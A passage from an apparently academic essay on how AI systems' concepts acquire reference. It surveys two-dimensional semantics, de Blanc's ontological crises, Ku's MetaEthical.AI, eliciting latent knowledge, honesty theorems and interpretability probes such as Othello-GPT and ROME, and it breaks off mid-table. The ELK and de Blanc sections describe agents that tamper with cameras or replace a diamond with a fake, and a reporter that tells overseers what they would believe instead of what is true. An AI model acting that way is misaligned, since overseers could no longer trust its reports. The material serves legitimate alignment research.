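A modest version of the account best withstands these objections. It treats a system's verdicts as evidence of what its concept applies to, without claiming that they give the concept its reference. We describe a case in terms whose reference is already settled and ask a particular system, as it is now, for a conditional verdict. Its verdicts are evidence if they are stable and don't change under reasonable ways of improving its reasoning. For a language model, we also have to decide what "a particular system" covers, which we hardly need to consider for a person.

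Suppose a chatbot judges in 96 of 100 conversations that a lump of pyrite isn't gold. When we ask the same network to speak as an eighteenth-century prospector, it says in 90 of 100 conversations that the lump is gold. The network may represent the lump as pyrite throughout and predict what a prospector would say, or the prospector's prompt may make it use a different concept. We could tell the prospector that the lump is made of iron and sulphur, and that the metal in rings is something else. If he says he has been fooled, his earlier answer looks like ignorance. If he insists that anything so bright is gold, he may have a different concept, but the network could also still be predicting what a prospector would say.

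Chalmers and Jackson already relativise verdicts to subjects. The astronomer Leverrier used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, so he could know without observation that Neptune, if it existed, did this. His wife might know only that Neptune was the thing her husband was looking for, so she would need to know his intentions to tell what the name referred to. We could similarly give the chatbot and the prospector separate intensions for "gold". That would describe their verdicts accurately, but it would assume that the prospector has concepts of his own, which is the point in dispute. If the same internal pattern produced both sets of verdicts, it would be more reasonable to attribute one concept to the network and treat the prospector's answers as fiction.

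A developer could further train the model on 10,000 examples that call pyrite "gold". The model would then classify pyrite as gold, and it might describe the training as having corrected an old mistake. If ideal conditions could include any kind of further training, we could obtain almost any verdict we wanted. It is better to ask about the system with the weights it has at a given time. Earlier training is then part of its history, and later training produces a successor, whose verdicts are evidence about the original only if we have reason to think the concept survived. This works less well for a system whose weights change continually during use, because they may not stay fixed long enough for us to collect all the verdicts we need.

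### Systems that defer to human usage

A model might have no firm view about what gold is, and treat the word as applying to whatever people apply it to. Chalmers and Jackson set such cases aside because their argument concerns speakers who don't defer to others. Chalmers suggests elsewhere that the disposition to defer can itself give a speaker's concept a primary intension, even if the speaker hasn't mastered the concept, as with Burge's patient.

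If a model defers in this way, its conditional verdicts will depend on the information about human speakers in the description. They will be correct if people use "gold" for the element, however little information the model has about chemistry. But we can't learn from these verdicts what makes "gold" refer to the element. For that, we have to examine the verdicts of the people the model defers to, and every objection in this section applies to those verdicts too.

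We also need to know whom the model defers to. A model that changes its answer whenever a user objects is deferring to that user, and its concept may amount to "whatever this user calls gold". We could test for deference to the community by describing a case where the user and the community disagree. The community may also be divided, since jewellers often call an alloy "gold" when a chemist would describe it as only three-quarters gold.

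Deference can settle what a word refers to only if someone applies the word without deferring. Putnam's division of linguistic labour works because some people can test whether a metal is gold instead of asking what others call it. Suppose people came to rely on language models to tell them what counts as gold, while the models kept applying the word to whatever people call gold. Each group's judgement would then depend on the other's. Neither would have any basis for judging a new alloy that nobody had classified, and idealising their reasoning wouldn't supply one.

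## Formal specifications in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and the problem of reference arises as soon as someone writes a goal down. A system can use the goal "Keep the gold in the vault" only if "gold" and "vault" refer to something in the model of the world it plans with. A programmer who built that model by hand can identify the right variables. If the system learned its model from data, there may be no such variables, and the system may later replace the model with a better one. Some researchers have therefore tried to define, in mathematics or code, how a goal stated in human terms should map onto a model that no human designed.

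### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of the world its ontology. He assumes the agent's goal is a utility function, which gives every state in the ontology a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces its ontology, the function may no longer apply to anything. For example, an agent with a classical physics ontology might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not include them at all.

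We could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, because the range of possible inputs stays the same. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, always tries to maximise a reward signal that it receives as input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for what we want, and the agent might manipulate it. If we want gold in a vault and reward the agent when a camera shows gold there, the agent might tamper with the camera instead of getting the gold.

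De Blanc instead constructs a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. It assigns each new state *s* a probability distribution over the old states *t*, and the agent values *s* at the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

*U*(new)(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) · *U*(old)(*t*)

To find φ, he considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A second map, which I call ψ, goes from old states to new ones. If the maps are good, each model can stand in for the other: we can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. De Blanc looks for the φ and ψ that minimise the total mismatch:

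Σₓ [ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ) ] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows the more they differ.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

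| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The new utility is 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the second square from the left, the new utilities would have been 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The agent would value the middle square about half as much as the goal square, although nobody had decided whether the middle square should count.

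De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states. That requirement alone would be open to the permutation argument, but he also assumes that the sensor readings and actions stay the same. If we removed the labels from the readings and actions too, a map that reversed the corridor would fit equally well, and the agent might go to the left end. Inputs and actions therefore serve as the first tier of a two-tiered theory.

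Formal specifications can't always supply the content the programmer intended. Suppose an agent's old model has two states, "yellow metal in the vault" and "vault empty", and the programmer, who wants gold, gives the first a utility of 1. The new model splits that state into "gold in the vault" and "pyrite in the vault", which look the same through the agent's camera. De Blanc's criterion maps both to "yellow metal in the vault", so the pyrite state also gets a utility of 1. The criterion gives a definite answer without using any information about what the programmer meant. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies.

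### Reading contents off a brain

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI starts from people's brains instead of a goal written by a programmer. Ku introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) and wrote the theory as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory. The program assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. From these it is supposed to work out what each person's brain states mean, what the person would value after making better decisions, and what goal an AI system should therefore have. Ku applies the method to humans, but its first stage needs only a causal model, so researchers could in principle apply that stage to a neural network, whose weights they already know.

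The program aims to find a decision algorithm that the brain implements, with states such as credences and preferences. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku sets out a condition for the map *f* from brain states to decision states. Letting the brain run and then translating the resulting state with *f* must give the same result as translating the initial state and then running the algorithm.

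A hypothetical device with three internal states shows how this works. Every second it receives either a yellow flash or darkness, and it closes its claw whenever it is in state 1 or 2.

| Present state | Next state after a flash | Next state after darkness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose *f* translates state 0 as OFF and states 1 and 2 as ON, with the rule that a flash leads to ON and darkness to OFF. If the device is in state 1 and receives a flash, it moves to state 2, which *f* translates as ON. Translating state 1 first gives ON, and under the rule a flash then leads to ON as well. The two results also match for the other five combinations of state and input. Translating states 0 and 1 as OFF and only state 2 as ON fails, because a flash takes one OFF state to OFF and the other to ON, so no single rule for OFF can be right.

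Other maps pass the test, including one that translates all three states as the same decision state. Ku therefore adds further criteria. The algorithm should compress the brain's behaviour, as the rule about flashes does by replacing six table entries with two. It should also have coherent probabilities, choose suitable means to its ends, and explain as much of the brain's behaviour as possible. The one-state map does badly on the last criterion because it can't explain when the claw closes. The requirements of coherence and rationality are Ku's version of charity, so this stage is a form of interpretivism.

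**Giving the states content.** We still don't know what ON stands for. It could represent a flash if the device wants to close its claw when light flashes, or darkness if the device wants to close its claw in the dark. The action is equally rational either way. Ku settles this with a basic assumption that sense data refer to their own occurrence. If we treat ON as the device's sense datum, it means roughly "this sensory state is occurring". It doesn't refer to gold, even if a gold bar reflected the light.

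Ku's program builds all other contents from sense data using logical and causal structure. Ku argues that a system refers to external things when its reasoning is best explained by contents such as "the cause of this and that sensory state". Suppose a more complex device has both a light sensor and a weight sensor. After a flash, it expects to feel something heavy, but it no longer expects this if it detects that someone has put a yellow filter over its light sensor. It treats the flash and the weight as effects of one thing, and treats interference with the sensor as breaking the connection. We then have a reason to attribute the content "the cause of this flash and this weight", which refers to gold if gold is the cause.

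Such contents work much like primary intensions, and Ku compares them with Chalmers's two-dimensional semantics. For a text-only model, the sense data would presumably be tokens, and its concept of gold would have to be something like "whatever leads people to write 'gold' in these contexts". But this description uses the concept of a cause, and a permuted relation could obey the same rules of reasoning as causation does. Ku's theory therefore seems to require that reference to causation, as well as to sense data, be fixed from the start.

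In MetaEthical.AI, idealised judgement determines what a person should value, not what their concepts refer to. Ku assumes that people have higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. A brain's rational utility function is the one its decision algorithm would reach if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards. To find it, the program simulates every possible continuation of the person and weights each one by how well its decisions meet those standards, how far it preserves the person's identity, and how likely it is.

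Suppose a collector values anything that looks like gold, but doesn't want to value things because of a mistake about what they are. In one continuation, with likelihood 0.7, a fashion for pyrite makes him value it even more. We score this continuation 0.2 for good decisions and 0.5 for identity. In another, with likelihood 0.3, he reads assay reports and loses interest in pyrite, and we score it 0.9 on both. If we simply multiply the three numbers for each continuation, the first gets a weight of 0.07 and the second gets 0.243, so the less likely one counts more than three times as much.

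The program then combines the continuations using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many sets of preferences into one. It restates each person's values in terms of what their concepts refer to, so that it can compare different people's values, and combines the restated values in the same way.

### Objections to MetaEthical.AI

Readers of Ku's posts doubted that anyone could carry out the computations. Ku replied that the only uncomputable part was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest might be "super-duper exponentially exponential" in computational complexity. Automated tests covered about 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones. Writing a theory as code is a good way to find missing steps, and Ku reports that early attempts to define a component often revealed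 philosophical gaps. But even error-free code would show only that the definitions are consistent with each other, not that sense data refer to their own occurrence or that people's concepts have the contents the program assigns.

Another objection is that the contents of a brain's states depend on what the brain is connected to. The same thermostat could be wired to a heater or an air conditioner, and we can't tell its goal for the room without knowing which. Ku accepts that reference depends on the world but holds that intension doesn't, and thinks the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. On this view, the wiring makes no difference to the thermostat's contents. A teleosemanticist would disagree, because someone installed the thermostat to control the room. On Ku's theory, unlike teleosemantics, a trained network and a duplicate that arose by chance would have the same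 intensions.

The part of the theory about values drew more questions. One reader asked how the program could distinguish a distortion from a genuine value, since the same tendency may be a bias in one person and a taste in another. Ku answers that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. We can evaluate those criteria too, but only by appealing to other criteria the person has. This avoids one kind of circularity, because the program assigns contents to the criteria before it idealises anything. The problem of choosing among idealisations remains, because the result depends on the relative weight we give to preserving identity and making better decisions.

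A reader pointed out that the original preferences only ranked outcomes, so they couldn't determine whether a person would prefer a middling outcome to an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that they should rank lotteries instead. The reader also pointed out that the compromise between people changes if we count two outcomes as one. Ku answered that this version takes the ontology as given, perhaps from an oracle or from the AI system's own model. That leaves de Blanc's problem unsolved, because the compromise may change if the system replaces its ontology, even though no person's values have changed.

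### What is so and what a human would believe

The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is how to train a system to report what it knows, including things its trainers can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system called the predictor predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the SmartVault carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera but still produce a video that looks good. The predictor seems to know about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict the video so well. The developers therefore train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

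The reporter could answer in two ways. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human concepts. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the room contains a diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that belief.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
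|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | no | no | no | yes |
| A thief puts a fake picture over the camera, and it visibly tears | no | no | no | yes |
| A thief puts a perfect picture over the camera | no | no | yes | no |

The developers can label only the cases that people understand. If each reporter gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 in the first three cases, each has an average loss of about 0.01, so the training data do not favour the translator. If people mislabel some of the cases, the simulator has a lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

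This resembles the problem of whether feedback can give a model's states functions about the world, but here the predictor may already represent the diamond. It is uncertain whether "diamond" in its answers refers to the diamond or to whatever would convince an observer. Christiano and colleagues say that a model understands a question if, for example, it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies its terms. This test is close to the method of described cases. A human simulator would predict those answers very well, so passing the test doesn't show that the model's own answers report what it knows.

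Christiano and colleagues try a series of solutions and look for a possible case in which each would fail. One is to have a person plan the tampering and then label the result, since the planner knows things an observer would miss. But a reporter could fit all the labels by simulating a more careful human who checks for every trick a person might think of, and it would still miss tampering that depends on physics no human knows. Another is to search for the changes to the human model of the world that would most improve its predictions, and let people label cases using the improved model. But the best model might no longer contain anything corresponding to "diamond", and the people would then face an ontological crisis of their own.

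The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, also ran a contest, and its *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that uses pairs of worlds. The camera shows the same thing in both worlds, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief has taken it in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a translator can give different ones. Rewarding different answers would therefore count against the simulator, but the answers would also have to differ about the diamond and not about some other fact that distinguishes the worlds.

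Developers could also penalise a property of the human simulator other than its answers. A simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which might make it more complex than a translator, so developers could penalise complexity. But if the predictor describes the world in terms of physical fields, translating from fields to diamonds could be even more complex. A simulator also seems to need the finished video, so developers could penalise reporters that use information the predictor computes late. But if the thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, a reporter can already tell at that point that people will believe the diamond is safe, while the predictor has not yet computed whether it is. The penalty would then favour the wrong reporter.

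These counterexamples show that the strategies are not guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case and considered only questions with clear answers. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but researchers were still working on the problem in 2026.

### Theorems about honesty and translation

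Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. They represent the world and the agent's beliefs about it as causal models. Given its inputs, the agent's answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if and only if no other value seems more probable to it:

Pr(*Y* = *y* | inputs) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | inputs), for every possible value *y*′

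The probabilities come from the agent's own model. If the agent thinks a lump is 60 per cent likely to be gold and 40 per cent likely to be pyrite, "gold" is the honest answer, even if the lump is pyrite.

Suppose the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and that this guess is always right during training but wrong in some situation outside it. An agent that reports the truth and an agent that simulates the evaluator to predict its guess then do equally well in training. If the training method accepts any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce the one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then under the theorem's assumptions every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator.

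The theorem about perfect feedback shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't cover training methods that favour some agents for reasons other than performance, such as their simplicity or internal states. Real training methods probably do this, but nobody has shown that they favour honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it which standard applies, so that developers can later ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Developers have no ideal evaluator to train with, so they would be relying on the model to generalise correctly to that standard.

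Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question is unambiguously about one of them. They therefore take reference as given. They acknowledge this, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. Suppose an agent has only the concept of yellow, shiny metal, and we ask it whether a lump is gold. "Yes" might be an honest answer to the question as the agent understands it, and still not tell us whether the lump is gold.

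*Natural Latents* (2025) examines when agents with different variables can translate between them. It considers two agents that agree about some observable facts but explain them using different hidden variables, and gives conditions that guarantee one agent's hidden variables are a function of the other's. The guarantee still holds if the conditions are met only approximately, which makes it more useful for real systems. If a human concept of gold met the conditions, the other agent's variables would contain the information needed to apply it. We would still have to find the function and check that the agent used it to answer questions about gold.

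## Experiments on internal representations

Interpretability researchers use probes to look for a translation of this kind, and interventions to check whether the network relies on the information a probe finds. Probe results therefore matter most to causal and informational theories, and intervention results to conceptual-role theories and interpretivism. Neither method shows how the state acquired its function, which a teleosemanticist would also want to know.

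### How a probe measures information

To build a probe for gold, a researcher could run a language model on 10,000 passages, half of them about gold, and save the activation vector that one layer computes for each passage. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total classifies the passage as being about gold. The researcher adjusts the weights using some of the passages and tests the probe on the others. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that does the same task and can detect more complicated patterns.

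Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains why a successful probe shows that the vectors carry information. If *Z* is the correct label and *h* is the activation vector, the information they share is the uncertainty about *Z* minus the uncertainty that remains once we know *h*. The remaining uncertainty can't be greater than the probe's average loss, so:

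*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − average loss of the probe

When half the passages are about gold, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits therefore shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a state can carry information about something without representing it. A probe also finds only the property it was trained to find. Sparse autoencoders avoid this because they learn features without labels (*From States to Dynamics*, 2026). But someone must then decide what each feature stands for, so the problem of choosing the right label is only postponed.

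### Harding's three conditions

Harding suggests that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** An activation vector can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. An invented example in the paper shows what each contributes. BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires that the activations carry information about parts of speech, that later processing uses this information, and that the vector for "waltzes" can indicate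 a verb even though the word is a noun. If the explanation is right, changing the vector to indicate a noun should correct the error.

The second condition is the hardest to test. We could remove the information and see whether the system does worse, but we don't know how the later layers read that information. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that makes the predictions of every successful and plausible probe less certain about the property, since any of these probes might resemble what the later layers do. The intervention should also leave everything else in the vector unchanged, which is difficult because one vector carries information about many properties. With gold, an intervention that removes information about the element could easily remove information about yellowness too. If the model then stopped predicting "ring" or "bullion", we wouldn't know which loss was responsible.

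*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies similar conditions to a small network with a state that tracks whether two inputs are the same. In one case the state indicates that two different inputs are the same, which may help explain why the network outputs the wrong label. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires instead that using the information enables robust behaviour related to the property. This behaviour can include consistent failure. For example, someone who always lines up the compass rose on a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map of Toronto.

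Neither set of conditions settles what GOLD refers to. Yetman stays neutral about whether language models represent the world or only features of text, and Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, partly to avoid the dispute about grounding. The same GOLD activations might meet Harding's three conditions as a representation of the word "gold" if the stipulated task is to predict text, and as a representation of the metal if the task is to identify minerals.

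### A network that learned Othello

The best-known experiments that combine the two methods use Othello-GPT, the network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times in a game.

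Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received only a list of squares for each game, such as "E6", with no board, rules or colours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

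They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20.4 per cent of squares. The best nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent, while nonlinear probes on an untrained network were wrong about at least 25 per cent. A powerful enough probe might work out the board by itself, but if these probes had done that, they should have done nearly as well on the untrained network.

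To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activations until the probe reported a different board. For example, they might change E6 from white to black:

*x* (new) = *x* − α · ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *x* is an activation vector, *L* measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board, and α sets the size of the step. The update works like the training rule described earlier, except that it changes the activations for one position instead of the weights. The researchers had to edit several layers in turn, because later layers also use earlier information that the edit didn't change.

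The researchers compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. Across another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, because the network couldn't have learned the right moves from games that reached those boards.

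### Black and white, or mine and yours

The nonlinear probe classified discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these labels fit the activations better.

| Probe | Best accuracy |
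|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, the researchers added a single "mine" vector to the activations at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding an "empty" vector to erase a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

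These results can separate "black" from "mine" only because the researchers included positions in which White was about to move. On Black's turns the two terms apply to exactly the same discs, so no probe could tell them apart, but on White's turns "mine" applies to the white discs. The nonlinear probe could recover the colours almost perfectly, so the presence of information about colour doesn't rule out either content. The case for "mine" is that a much simpler probe can read it and that the same direction works for both players. It also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once we describe the discs as mine and yours. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess-playing language models also succeeded with "mine" and "yours" but not with "white" and "black".

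The board state doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use a shortcut, since most empty squares become legal moves towards the end of a game. But its representation of the board still affected its predictions in these late positions, where editing that representation left an average of only 0.112 errors.

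The network might have one concept of "mine" or a separate state for each of the 64 squares. Independent probes can't tell us which, because they treat "mine on E6" and "mine on A4" as unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) therefore uses probes that treat squares and colours as distinct concepts, and reports that the separate directions share structure. This bears on whether the network has concepts in the sense of reusable states. The same question applies to GOLD. A model might have one state for selling gold and an unrelated one for melting it, and a probe trained on both kinds of passage could add the two together.

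### How much does the text give away?

A high probe score can mean very little if the input itself makes the answer easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well we could predict the property from simple features of the input, such as which words or letters it contains. The ceiling is how well we could predict it from the whole input. What matters is how far the probe gets from the floor to the ceiling:

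share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, Garg used a floor that accounts for who placed each disc but ignores later changes of colour. It identifies 80 per cent of squares correctly. The linear probe for black and white scores only 74 per cent in Garg's figures, so its share of the available range is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.30. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network tracks changes of colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovers 92 per cent of the available range, so the main Othello result still holds under this test.

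Other published results are weaker evidence. Researchers trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a language model from Meta, and the probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. But Garg found that a classifier based only on short sequences of text in the conversation was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The conversations came from role-play in which the "user" deliberately revealed these attributes. The model might represent them, but the probe scores don't show that it does.

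A probe for gold could easily have the same problem, because words such as "bullion" and "carat" probably identify most passages about gold. A better test is whether a probe still works when the wording changes. Garg describes probes that were trained on comparisons between numbers to detect whether a statement is true, then tested on translations from Spanish to English. They were right 97 per cent of the time, while the text-only classifier did no better than chance.

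### Places on a map

Language models trained on ordinary text are a harder case than Othello. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the probes accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in location across the world, but only 36 per cent within New York City. Similar probes accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in historical figures' dates of death.

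The probes produced a recognisable map of the world, but Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might not contain one. Suppose the model represents only which country each city is in. A probe could learn the average latitude and longitude of each country and place every city at its country's average. The result would look like a rough map, even though the coordinates came from the probe rather than the model.

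To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164 in the largest model. The probes tended to get a country's relative position right but not its exact location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location, because groupings that cross national borders might produce the same result.

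Spelling also explains part of the success. Garg found that short sequences of letters in the names account for 61 per cent of the variation in location across the world, presumably because spelling gives clues about language and region. The published probes recover 63 to 77 per cent of what remains, so they find something beyond spelling. But for New York City, spelling alone accounts for 33 per cent of the variation, about as much as the best probe.

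### Similar geometry, different property

The possible mistake about countries is an example of a general problem, which is that networks with similar internal geometry can respond to different properties. Suppose two networks classify samples of gold, silver, copper and pyrite, and each places its states for them at the same points along a line. The first responds to density and the second to price. Both properties put the samples in the same order, so a researcher who compared distances between the states would conclude that the networks represent the same thing. A sample of tungsten would show the difference, because it is about as dense as gold but much cheaper. The first network would place it next to gold, and the second much further away.

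Even a difference within one network may not affect how that network operates. Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* distinguishes the ways a representational medium can vary from the variations to which a system's operations are sensitive. A layer might arrange its states along a line by density, but if later layers respond only to whether a state is above some threshold, the finer arrangement has no effect on them. To test for such an effect, a researcher would have to move a state slightly along the line and see whether anything later in the network changes. Structural correspondence theories also require this kind of sensitivity.

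### Editing a fact

The Othello interventions changed activations, which last only while the network processes one input. Other researchers have tried to change what a language model stores in its weights. Chalmers connects this difference with the one between standing beliefs and active judgements. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, but judges it only when the thought is active. In a network, the weights would encode the belief and the activations the judgement.

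Meng and colleagues developed a way to find and edit such facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The first step, causal tracing, tries to find which states matter to a prediction. For a fact such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it works like this:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers for "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes much less likely.
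3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations, and measure how far this raises the probability of "Paris".

The early and middle layers were especially important. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found a similar pattern in a two-layer toy model, where the first layer scored higher than the second.

The second step is an edit called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats a table of weights *W* as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the researcher finds the key *k* that the model computes for the tower and a value *v* that leads it to answer "Rome". The researcher then adds a simple table Δ to the weights so that:

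(*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*

If this changed the model's concept of the Eiffel Tower, its other answers should change too. A person who came to believe the tower was in Rome would mention it when asked to list Roman landmarks. But Meng and colleagues noted that their edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

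*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested such edits more thoroughly. In one case, the researchers edited a model to name a lawyer instead of a dentist as the person to see about a toothache. Edits succeeded much less often on reversed statements and synonyms than on the original wording. The researchers concluded that ROME changes only the association between particular tokens, and that what it edits looks more like fragile patterns of wording than knowledge of facts.

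This is good evidence against reading a successful edit as a change of belief. It is weaker evidence that the model has no concept of a dentist or the Eiffel Tower, because the edit may have changed only one of several routes by which the model produces the word. Li and colleagues changed several layers at once to alter the Othello board, while a ROME edit changes weights in a single layer.

### Referential profiles

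Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that it is a mistake to look for one link between a word or state and one thing. We can't inspect such a link in other people's minds, so we judge that someone is talking about Paris because they can distinguish it from other cities, answer questions about it and accept corrections. Rhee calls the structure behind these abilities a referential profile. It includes descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings, social uses and practices of correction, which together lead an expression to pick out its referent.

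A language model has no perceptions or memories of Paris, but Rhee argues that training turns the relations in people's writing about the city into relations between the model's weights and activation vectors. The resulting profile of Paris is spread across many parts of the network, overlaps with other profiles, and activates differently depending on context. This would help explain how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

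The argument is philosophical, and Rhee treats the experimental evidence for it as indirect. This evidence includes features for particular things, directions that correspond to emotions, and "knowledge neurons", which researchers had linked to particular facts. The knowledge neurons are less convincing evidence because fact editing is brittle.

Parts of the profile for gold can conflict. The profile would include "yellow", "heavy", "bullion", "atomic number 79" and the practice of testing suspicious samples. Pyrite fits some of these and not others, so we need to know which parts take priority. If people's practices of correction have shaped the model enough, the chemical tests should override the colour. But in an overlapping, distributed profile, colour could take priority in one context and chemistry in another. GOLD would then have no single extension, even if the model talked about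 gold fluently.

### A test for gold

An ordinary probe for gold doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Typical passages about gold concern the element, describe something yellow and shiny, and contain the word "gold", while typical other passages do none of these things. A probe could therefore score 100 per cent if the vectors carried information about any one of the three.

To separate them, a researcher needs passages with every combination. This table gives invented percentages for how often GOLD might be active on a few hundred passages of each kind.

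| What the passage describes | Element 79? | Looks like gold? | Contains "gold"? | GOLD active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gold wedding ring | yes | yes | yes | 95% |
| A yellow ring whose atoms have 79 protons | yes | yes | no | 90% |
| A white-gold ring | yes | no | yes | 88% |
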